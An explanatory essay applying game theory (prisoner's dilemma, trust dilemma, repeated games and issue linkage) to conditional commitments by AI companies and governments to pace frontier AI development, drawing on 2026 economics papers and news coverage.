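# Conditioning Cooperation on AI Safety on What Rivals Do

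## What it means to make cooperation depend on a rival

A conditional commitment is a promise to act in a stated way only if, or only as long as, others act in a stated way. In AI the promise usually concerns restraint, such as delaying a model or pacing (developing AI capabilities more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up). Rivals are a large part of why such restraint is risky. A company that slows down alone may lose the market to a less careful competitor, and a government that holds back its industry may fall behind a foreign programme. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the whole industry to pace itself, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Such a call leaves open what each company will do if the others carry on as before, which a conditional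 commitment is meant to settle in advance.

An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an in-kind condition because the company asks for the same sort of conduct that it offers. A hypothetical government might instead discuss AI safety with a rival power only if that power eased its export controls on advanced chips. This is linkage, which means making cooperation in one domain depend on the rival's conduct in another.

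In-kind conditions need not match the promise exactly. OpenAI's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. Under linkage, one half of the bargain can even work against the other. Easier access to chips, for example, does not by itself make AI development safer and may well speed it up.

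### One round of the game

A table of payoffs shows why a party would want to make its cooperation depend on what a rival does. The numbers come from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economics paper on what an agreement to pause frontier AI would need. Each of two parties either restrains itself or advances. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the party on the left.

| | Rival restrains | Rival advances |
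|---|---|---|
| **Party restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Party advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A party's payoff is C (2.5) if both parties hold back, T (3.2) if it advances alone, R (1.0) if both advance and S (0.6) if it holds back while its rival advances. Gan calculates these from a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control, which the parties split evenly unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a party's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. So C is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and T is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. These inputs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The order of the payoffs matters more than their size.

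Suppose both parties choose once, at the same time. If the rival restrains itself, advancing yields 3.2 and restraint yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and restraint yields 0.6. Advancing is better either way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 2.5 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, defined by the order T > C > R > S. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the name to the leading AI companies. Anthropic has described the situation that produces the lowest payoff, S. In a passage of its policy document quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, it warns that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

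If C is instead higher than T, a party that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, and advances only if it fears the rival will advance. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare when they doubt the others. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) is a trust dilemma. They reason that if such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, building it invites attack from rivals, makes losing control of it more likely and more disastrous, and gives a few people at home overwhelming power. On their account, even the winner would have preferred that nobody race. In their table, mutual restraint is worth 10, advancing alone 2, mutual racing 1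 and lone restraint 0.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in a trust dilemma, so a party still needs some confidence in its rival. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint pays when

p × (C − T) ≥ (1 − p) × (R − S).

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the condition is 8p ≥ 1 − p, so p must be at least 11%. They infer that states could cooperate even if verification is far from perfect. In a less encouraging example from the same paper, a state builds a system even though it does not want supremacy, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it does not.

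Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on how dangerous it is to advance alone. Gan's formula assumes a 20% chance that a lone advance causes catastrophe, and T falls below C once that chance exceeds 34%. Informed people's estimates differ by more than those 14 percentage points. The two parties may also disagree, with one seeing a trust dilemma and the other a prisoner's dilemma. Someone drafting a conditional promise will rarely know which one the rival sees, so the cautious assumption is T > C.

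*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) examines the same problem among companies and lists five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, which is p above. The others correspond to the four payoffs: a higher C, a higher S (a company loses less if it shows restraint and others don't), a lower T and a lower R.

### Playing again tomorrow

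Companies and governments decide whether to cooperate again with each model and each budget, so a party that breaches today can lose its rival's restraint tomorrow. How much this deters a breach depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to this one.

Suppose both parties use the harshest simple strategy, permanent retaliation: restrain until the rival advances once, then advance for ever. A party that keeps to the bargain gets C in every period, which adds up to

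C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A party that breaks it gets T once and R in every period after that:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Rearranged, the condition is

**T − C ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (C − R).**

On the left is the temptation, what a party gains at once by breaking cooperation while the other keeps to it. On the right is the gain from cooperation in each later period, weighted by how much the party cares about later periods. In Gan's table the temptation is 0.7 and the gain 1.5, so δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 0.47 and δ at least 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. (Gan's paper also contains the figure 32%, but as a probability of detection in a single round. The same fraction, (T − C)/(T − R), comes out of both calculations.)

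Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. A player using it restrains in the first period and afterwards copies what the rival did in the period before. The rival could advance once, accept one period of retaliation, and then return to restraint, but it gains nothing by doing so if T − C ≤ δ × (C − S), which here means δ of at least 0.37. Tit-for-tat therefore requires slightly more patience than permanent retaliation, but it allows cooperation to resume after a single breach. Askell and colleagues make the related point that some forgiveness keeps errors and misreadings from starting a spiral of distrust.

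Repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. For example, suppose each party chooses between permanent retaliation and always advancing, and later periods are discounted by δ = 0.5. Always advancing against a retaliator then yields an average payoff of 2.1, less than the 2.5 from lasting cooperation.

| Game | C | T | R | S | Lowest p at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
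| Gan's values, played once | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | none |
| Katzke and Futerman's values, played once | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| Gan's values, repeated with δ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 33% |

A threshold of 0.32 may be harder to meet than it looks, even though most organisations give next year more than a third of the weight of this one. If advancing alone were worth 10 instead of 3.2, the threshold would be 0.83. δ also reflects more than patience, because it includes the chance that there will be a next period in which the rival can still respond. A party that gives the future a weight of 0.9, but sees only a 30% chance that a breach would leave the rival able to respond, has an effective δ of 0.27, and the bargain fails. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that very rapid AI progress would make the game more like a single round, though they also consider a perpetual race with no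 finishing line, where repetition still encourages cooperation. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when the last round is known. Nobody has a reason to show restraint in that round, so nobody has a reason to show it in the round before, and the same applies to every earlier round.

### When a threat or a promise is credible

A promise or threat is credible if the listener knows that the speaker will want to carry it out when the time comes. A conditional commitment contains both a promise (we hold back if you do) and a threat (we advance if you don't), and the listener needs a separate reason to believe each.

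In a single round, the promise is credible only if C is at least T. It is not credible in the prisoner's dilemma, because once the rival has restrained itself, the speaker would rather take 3.2 (T) than 2.5 (C). Repeating the game makes the promise credible when δ is high enough. The threat is credible only if R > S, a condition Gan also finds for the threat to restart development after a breach. The table meets this condition by a modest margin, with R at 1.0 and S at 0.6.

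The margin can vanish if racing becomes too dangerous. Greater danger at first makes cooperation easier, because the gain from cooperation grows. But in Gan's formula, if the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race rises from 40% to above about 53%, R drops below S. A party whose rival has broken the agreement would then rather hold back than race, and the rival can count on that. The game becomes chicken, in which each side does best by persuading the other that it will not yield. Advocates of a pause who stress how lethal a race would be may be weakening the threat of retaliation that keeps both sides in the agreement.

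Strategies for repeated play also have credibility problems. After a breach, both parties would gain 1.5 per period by resuming cooperation, so a rival may doubt that retaliation would be permanent. If both sides play strict tit-for-tat, one breach makes them take turns retaliating forever. An injured party with δ above 0.37 would do better by not retaliating, and the offender may foresee this. The usual fix is to require the offender to accept one period of retaliation without retaliating in turn.

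A speaker can also change its own payoffs so that it loses more by breaking its word. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a public statement that puts the speaker's reputation at stake. They doubt that any such device could bind a state when its survival is in question, and they put more faith in verification, which makes a breach visible without changing the payoffs. Visibility may be enough in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a visible breach must also have consequences. A written policy also doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that Anthropic once committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise that policy, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out in defending the change.

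### Companies and states

The same table fits two companies or two governments, but competition law limits only what companies can do about it. Holland & Knight warn that US law may treat an agreement among AI developers to slow down as a pact between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown in September. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Several current and former antitrust officials think that existing law already leaves room for safety cooperation, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But one of them alluded to official guidance on sharing information about cyber threats,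 and that guidance does not clearly cover promises about the pace of development, such as "we slow down if you do".

States can also impose penalties in other domains, whereas a company whose competitor breaks a mutual pause can often do little more than resume its own work. In November 2026 the United States tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures days before the two governments were due to hold an AI dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* points out that China could have retaliated without announcing anything new, by letting its suspension of curbs on gallium exports lapse. In the formula, a penalty worth x per period raises the right-hand side to [δ/(1 − δ)] × (C − R + x). With x = 0.5, the δ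 that Gan's table requires falls from 0.32 to 0.26, provided the rival believes the punisher will bear its own share of the cost.

Companies also lack the power to inspect, since they have no right to enter a competitor's premises. A government can compel developers on its own soil to open their records and data centres. It needs a foreign state's consent to inspect there, but it can watch from outside without it, and Katzke and Futerman expect the very large data centres of a superintelligence project to be hard to hide. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's to internal systems and training processes. Competitors would then have a source they can trust, but only about companies that had agreed to let the evaluators in.

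## Deciding whether to attach a condition

A party that wants to hold back on AI can do so in four ways. It can restrain itself whatever others do. It can act in parallel with its rival, where each side takes the safety measures it thinks worthwhile for its own sake and the two exchange information without bargaining. It can attach an in-kind condition, or it can use linkage. The choice depends largely on how much the party would lose by holding back when its rival does not.

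### Restraint without a condition

Most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which quotes the campaign group Pause AI asking for a treaty that China would also sign. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field but would not bring about the wider deliberation that is needed. OpenAI also holds that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

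Gan calculates how long a leader could halt before a follower caught up. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let a be the share of the original gap that its own research closes each month, and k the share of the remaining gap that it closes by learning. Then

months to catch up = (1/k) × ln(1 + k/a).

When the leader halts, a follower that is six months behind, with a = 3.4% and k = 13.3%, starts out closing one sixth of the original gap per month. It slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to learn. After six months, when it would have caught up at its initial speed, 31% of the gap remains and the follower is moving at less than half that speed. It catches up after 12 months.

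Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and calculates how much of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader for both figures to hold. The share is about 80%, or 81% in a fuller version in which research speeds up over time. If the true share is lower, the leader has less time. Gan calculates 9.1 months when learning supplies 61% of the follower's progress, 7.6 months at 41%, and 4.4 months against a follower that learns nothing from the leader but has equal computing power.

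The follower in Gan's model is weak on its own, with research equal to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would achieve. Astral Codex Ten instead starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power over China. On Gan's assumptions, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months.

Gan also simulates how a pause affects the chance of a global catastrophe. The chance is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and puts the freed computing power into safety research, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. So nearly all the benefit of a one-year pause comes from the leader's own restraint, because the leader's systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk when both race. The rival's restraint mainly makes a longer pause possible. A leader pausing alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its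 lead, whereas a mutual pause lowers the chance to 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36.

These percentages assume that unpaced development by the leader alone carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's systems. If each country's systems instead stay dangerous until that country has finished, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the leader's pause, 99% in a race, and still 79% with a 24-month mutual pause. The difference between 29% and 27% is therefore a poor reason to tell a government to go first. It is safer to conclude only that a leader can hold back for some months without losing its lead, but needs the rival's cooperation to hold back for much longer.

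The risk also depends on how the leader restrains itself. A leader can slow down and stay ahead as long as its research moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, this takes only 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50% it uses for capability research at full speed. But a cap on monthly risk raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. If the leader instead puts 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the chance falls to 41%.

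### When a leader gains by slowing first

Gan's simulations set the follower's path in advance, whereas *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets both sides choose. Two firms each pick a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Pacing here means moving along the threshold at speed g.

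Two patterns of behaviour matter. In one, both firms race for ever. In the other, a firm that is behind races to catch up, a leader may wait for it, and firms that are level pace together unless they are already too far above the threshold. Which pattern can last depends on the effective hazard λ. This is the constant risk of disaster under which racing from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual risk.

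| Effective hazard | Which pattern can last | What a condition can do |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Little, since a promise to pace would not last |
| λ between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | Help both firms move from racing to pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Little, since a leader gains by slowing even if its rival will not |

The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is what two firms that are level gain by racing together instead of pacing together. Racing is faster by 1 − g, and each unit of shared progress raises profits at rate α − β. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer to race. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is what a leader gives up by slowing down alone, since it loses 1 − g of its own progress, worth α per unit. If the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader at the threshold does better to slow down for a while, even against a rival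 that will always race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9, so both patterns can last. The leader is at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. Racing at once earns the leader 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If the leader instead slows down until the follower catches up, it earns 0.340 if the follower then keeps racing and the leader races too, or 0.370 (calculated from the paper's formulas) if the follower also slows down. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to join it.

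A leader can rationally hold back while its follower races. In the model, only the more capable firm's position creates risk, so a follower adds none by catching up. Once the two are level, the follower would create risk by going further, and it has profits of its own to lose. By giving up its lead, the leader gets a rival with the same reason to slow down.

A leader that promises to pause only if the follower pauses would have to keep racing as the follower caught up, even while the follower was still behind. It would do better to promise to pause unless the follower passes it. However, the model behind this advice leaves out the danger from the follower's own systems, which in Gan's scenario account for 10 of the 29 percentage points of risk that remain when the leader pauses alone.

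Nobody knows the hazard for AI, so nobody knows which of the three rows applies. It is clearer that faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing, and that the ability to hide new capabilities makes it harder to sustain. The model covers firms that count only their own lost profits, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

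### Acting in parallel

Some safety measures are worth taking whatever the rival does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, builds an approach on them that he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now. He argues that each government should reduce the risks because its own security requires it, and share methods that help the other do the same. He counts tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control among the most valuable methods to share. Some methods also make a rival's systems slightly more capable, and Sheehan would probably accept sharing one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

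In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explicitly rule out conditions. In parallel action as they understand it, neither side tests models or restrains development only because the other agrees to do so. Their precedent is a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

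Parallel action needs no inspectors, and a rival's failure doesn't give anyone a reason to stop. Sheehan also argues that safety work done as a half-hearted concession to another country won't succeed. Talks are also useful in themselves, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's safeguards will assume the worst.

Parallel steps, however, give neither side assurance about what the other will do. Sheehan accepts that American officials could not simply believe Chinese counterparts who said they took a risk very seriously. He expects a dialogue to show whether the other side has thought hard about the danger. But a government can understand a danger and still advance because it expects its rival to. The nuclear statement is an easy case, since a government that keeps humans in charge of its weapons probably loses little if the other does not. A government that paused AI development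 for a long time could lose far more if its rival carried on. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

Others want the US–China dialogue to go further. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use it to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to ask until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Part of the disagreement is about what should come first, because a later agreement on dangerous capabilities would need the same tests that parallel action would develop.

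### Asking for something in return

An in-kind condition makes sense when a party would accept a restraint if its rival did too, but not alone. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose such a scheme, in which developers coordinate a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's terms for stopping, as Quartz reported them, are that several well-resourced labs in more than one country stop under the same conditions and can each verify that the others have stopped.

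The most detailed proposal for governments is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarises. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but left open whether one would ever be necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

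The drawback of an in-kind condition is that it gives the rival a say over the party's own safety policy. A company that promises to slow down only if its competitors do is also saying that it won't if they don't. This is reasonable if slowing down alone would achieve nothing, but it does harm if slowing down alone would make the company's own systems safer without setting it back much.

Linkage can put more pressure on a rival, but few people in the debate on US–China safety talks support it. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials only want looser chip controls in exchange for safety measures. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a trade of better chips for limits on China's open-source models. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, also wants to keep them out of the talks.

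### How sure of the rival a party must be

Katzke and Futerman claim that the race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which a state will hold back as long as it is confident that its rival will too. This is true only if a state that builds superintelligence while its rival holds back ends up worse off than if neither had built it.

The dangers they cite (war, loss of control and concentrated power) may each be smaller in that case than in a full race. Part of the danger of losing control comes from haste, and a state whose rival is holding back can take more time. A rival will attack only if it discovers the project and expects to keep the war limited. Concentrated power threatens a democracy, but the people who decide on the project may expect to hold that power themselves, and an authoritarian government has fewer checks and balances to lose. The claim could still be true,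 since such a system might be uncontrollable however slowly a state builds it. But the order of the payoffs is a judgement about risks, and informed governments could differ on it.

Even in a trust dilemma, the confidence a party needs varies widely. The condition for restraint, solved for the probability p that the rival restrains itself, is

p ≥ (R − S) / [(C − T) + (R − S)].

With Katzke and Futerman's values, p must be at least 11%. They write that the required probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing (C − R) widens. But under the formula, the required probability can be high despite a wide gap if advancing alone (T) is nearly as good as mutual restraint. Raising T from 2 to 9 while keeping their other values the same increases the required probability to 50%.

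Their example is more demanding still. A state sees a 10% risk in building the system and a 20% chance that its rival will build, so it builds. It would hold back only if something brought that 20% below 10%, which means it must be more than 90% sure that its rival won't build. This is still a trust dilemma, but one that requires very good verification.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also oppose racing, but their table is not a trust dilemma. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing have in mind: T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 0. They lower R to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and T to 3 because a decisive lead is hard to secure when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. T then equals C, so a party gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival, but it loses by holding back if there is any chance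 that the rival will race. They caution against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order, and add that some catastrophes might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case against racing.

The best case for going first without a condition is their argument that restraint changes what the rival does. A country that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, so holding back raises p. This argument rests partly on their view in 2025 that no race to human-level AI was under way, for which they cited low government investment and the free movement of talent between labs and countries. By July 2026, Sheehan was describing an accelerating race between the two countries. If a race has begun, a party that holds back has to change its rival's mind as well as avoid alarming it.

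The trust-dilemma argument, as Katzke and Futerman make it, also applies only to superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. A company deciding whether to delay its next commercial model therefore can't rely on the argument.

### A procedure for deciding

1. **Pick out the steps worth taking alone.** Ask what the party would do if it knew that the rival would do nothing. Tests for dangerous capabilities usually belong here, and so may a pause that is short compared with the party's lead. These steps should carry no condition, which would only supply an excuse for dropping them.

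2. **Ask whether the party would keep the remaining promises if the rival matched them.** If it would advance anyway, because the temptation is too great or it sees little danger, the condition is again an excuse. It lets the party blame the rival for a choice it has already made.

3. **Ask whether the rival's choice is still open.** A condition adds something if the rival wants the party's restraint and would change its own conduct to get it. It adds nothing if the rival would hold back anyway. If the rival will race regardless or cannot do what the condition demands, the condition only justifies the party's own race.

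4. **Check that the party could learn of a breach in time to respond.** If it could not, suspicion will decide whether the promise holds, and a party that wants to leave can always find grounds for suspicion.

5. **Attach the condition only to what is left.** A leader might hold its position for the first few months whatever happens, and for longer only if the follower stops when it draws level.

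## Choosing the condition: AI conduct or conduct in another domain

A party that attaches a condition has to choose which of the rival's actions the condition covers. An in-kind condition is the natural place to start, but the threat of resuming the race deters only a rival that would lose more from the race than it would gain by breaking the agreement. If that threat is too weak, the party can look for leverage in another domain where the two cooperate, such as trade. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each side notices any breach at once.

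### Adding up two domains

In a single domain, cooperation lasts if the temptation, T − C, is no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the gain from cooperation, C − R. Now suppose that two governments cooperate on both AI (domain 1) and trade (domain 2). Each threatens to stop cooperating in both, permanently, if the other breaks its word in either. A government that keeps its word gets C₁ + C₂ in every period, which adds up to

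(C₁ + C₂)/(1 − δ).

A government that breaks one agreement will lose its rival's cooperation in both domains, so it may as well break both agreements at once. It then gets

T₁ + T₂ + δ(R₁ + R₂)/(1 − δ).

Keeping both agreements is at least as good when

**(T₁ − C₁) + (T₂ − C₂) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(C₁ − R₁) + (C₂ − R₂)].**

The sum of the temptations must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the sum of the gains. This pooled test assumes that payoffs are additive across the two domains and that δ is the same in both.

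Suppose δ = 0.7, so δ/(1 − δ) is about 2.33. Suppose also that AI restraint brings each government a gain of 2 per period, with a temptation of 6, and trade brings a gain of 5, with a temptation of 3.

| Agreement | Temptation | Gain × 2.33 | Does it last? | Lowest δ at which it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 6 | 4.7 | No | 0.75 |
| Trade alone | 3 | 11.7 | Yes | 0.38 |
| AI and trade, linked | 9 | 16.3 | Yes | 0.56 |
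| AI alone, higher temptation | 15 | 4.7 | No | 0.88 |
| AI and trade, linked, higher temptation | 18 | 16.3 | No | 0.72 |

AI restraint fails by itself, but only by 1.3. Trade has 8.7 to spare, and the link puts that surplus to work in AI.

The pair lasts only if the AI temptation is no higher than 13.3. If it rises to 15, the surplus is too small and the pair fails. A rigid link, which ends trade cooperation whenever AI restraint ends, then does harm, because the trade agreement would have lasted by itself. Each government loses 5 per period that it could have kept. A government that badly underestimates what its rival would gain by advancing alone may therefore lose a sound trade agreement as well.

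Linking two agreements doesn't help if a government would break each of them separately, because two temptations that are each too large add up to one that is too large. But the two governments may have different payoffs. Suppose the first government has the payoffs in the top half of the table, while the second has them reversed, with a temptation of 6 in trade and 3 in AI. Separately, neither agreement lasts, since the first government would break the AI agreement and the second would break the trade agreement. Linked, both last, because each government weighs a combined temptation of 9 against 16.3. Linkage helps most in cases like this, so a party drafting a condition should look for a domain in which the rival has more to lose than in AI.

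The discount factor may also differ between domains. Suppose a government's lone advance in AI would be so hard to respond to that the effective δ for AI is only 0.27, while δ for trade stays at 0.7. The right-hand side is then 0.7 + 11.7, or 12.4, which still exceeds 9. So linkage can help when retaliation in AI would come too late. But it will not help if advancing alone would make a government powerful enough to stop fearing a loss of trade. The lower δ would then apply to both domains, and the right-hand side would fall to 2.6.

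### Making a deal and keeping one

The pooled test is about enforcement, meaning whether two parties keep an agreement, but diplomats more often use linkage to reach one. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) describes most of the well-known cases as apparent attempts by countries to use a strong position on one issue to gain leverage on others. Richard Nixon's administration, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then occupied. Tollison and Willett add a second reason for linkage, drawn from the economics of exchange, which is that countries with different priorities can both gain by trading concessions.

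Suppose that under an AI restraint deal, one government would gain 4 per period and the other would lose 1, while under a trade deal, the first would lose 1 and the second would gain 3. They would sign neither deal by itself. If they signed both, the first government would gain 3 per period and the second would gain 2.

Both governments then want to sign, but they may not both keep their word. For the second government, a gain of 2 per period is worth 4.7 when δ is 0.7. If its temptations in the two domains add up to more than that, it will sign the package and later break it. It also gets nothing from AI restraint itself, so it will hold back only as long as the trade concession depends on it. A package of traded concessions therefore needs linkage for enforcement too. But linkage for enforcement doesn't require traded concessions. In the table, both agreements benefit both governments,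 and neither government makes a concession on one to obtain the other.

Adding issues to a negotiation can make a deal harder to reach. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argues that adding an issue can give one side a gain at the other's expense, create terms that both would accept, or destroy such terms where they existed. He also warns that a wider negotiation can become unintentionally complex and needs more information and organisation. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, use "tie-in" for a requirement that agreements span several domains. A tie-in between AI and trade could block a trade deal that both governments wanted, much as a rigid link can end one that both were honouring.

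Resistance to linkage in the debate on US–China AI talks is mostly about its use in bargaining. One can agree with Sheehan that the United States should not trade looser chip controls for safety measures, and still think a trade penalty should back an AI agreement that both governments want for its own sake.

### When the second domain adds nothing

Economists worked out much of the theory of linked enforcement by studying collusion, in which firms cooperate at their customers' expense. They traditionally held that firms that compete with each other in many markets collude more easily, because a firm that cuts its price in one market can expect retaliation in all of them. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) found that contact across markets often helps firms collude, but adds nothing if the firms are identical, the markets are identical, and unit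 costs stay the same at any scale.

The fourth of Spagnolo's *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition* (1999) proves that adding a second identical market does not make collusion easier to sustain. Suppose two firms share a market at the monopoly price, and each earns half the monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts the other takes the whole profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. It gains half the monopoly profit now and loses the same amount in every later period, so collusion lasts if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. A second identical market doubles both the gain and the loss, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

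A government choosing a domain to link with AI should therefore ask how much surplus the domain has, meaning how far its weighted gain exceeds its temptation. Linking restraint on one type of AI model to restraint on a second, equally tempting type would not help sustain either. According to Spagnolo, most of the cases in which Bernheim and Whinston found that contact helps involve differences between firms or markets, for instance in costs, the number of competitors or how fast demand grows. These differences leave a surplus in one market that firms can use in another.

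Data on airlines fit the general idea. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* reports that airlines with little contact across markets do not cooperate in setting fares, while those that meet in many markets coordinate almost perfectly. More contact made a difference only where contact was low or moderate to begin with. However, airlines can see one another's fares, so the comparison is weaker for AI development, where breaches may not be visible at once.

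Spagnolo shows that linkage can help even when the games are identical. He drops the assumption that payoffs simply add up. Suppose a firm's managers care less about each extra unit of profit as total profit grows. Linking two markets then favours cooperation, because losing both at once hurts the managers more than twice as much as losing one, and cheating in both at once brings them less than twice the satisfaction of cheating in one.

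In his example, managers value a total profit of π at ln(1 + π). With a monopoly profit of 10 in each market, his formulas give these thresholds:

| What the firms sustain | Lowest δ |
|---|---|
| Collusion in both markets, each enforced separately | 0.38 |
| Collusion in one market only | 0.25 |
| Collusion in both markets, linked | 0.21 |

At a δ of 0.23, the firms can collude in both markets if they link the two agreements, and in neither if they don't. This would be impossible if the payoffs from the two markets simply added up.

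Spagnolo extends the result to any repeated games whose payoffs are substitutes, meaning that a player who does well in one game cares less about the other. AI and trade might fit this description. A government whose economy has just lost a major trading partner may find an added security threat harder to bear. But it may also become more eager for the income and power that advanced AI could bring, which would increase its temptation to defect. A drafter who can't tell which effect is stronger should rely on the surplus alone.

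### When temptations come one at a time

The pooled test adds up the temptations because a party can break both agreements at once. In *Interactions across multiple games* (2026), Bendor, Bolte and colleagues study teams that face at most one game in any period, either a "good" one, in which cooperation benefits society, or a "bad" one, in which it does harm. For example, a police officer may have to decide one day whether to back up a partner in danger and another day whether to report that partner for taking a bribe. An officer who betrays a partner in either situation loses that partner's cooperation in both.

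Future gains from both games still add up, each weighted by how often that game comes up, but an officer faces only one temptation at a time. Cooperation in both games therefore lasts if the larger temptation, rather than the sum of the two, is at most δ/(1 − δ) times the total expected gain per period.

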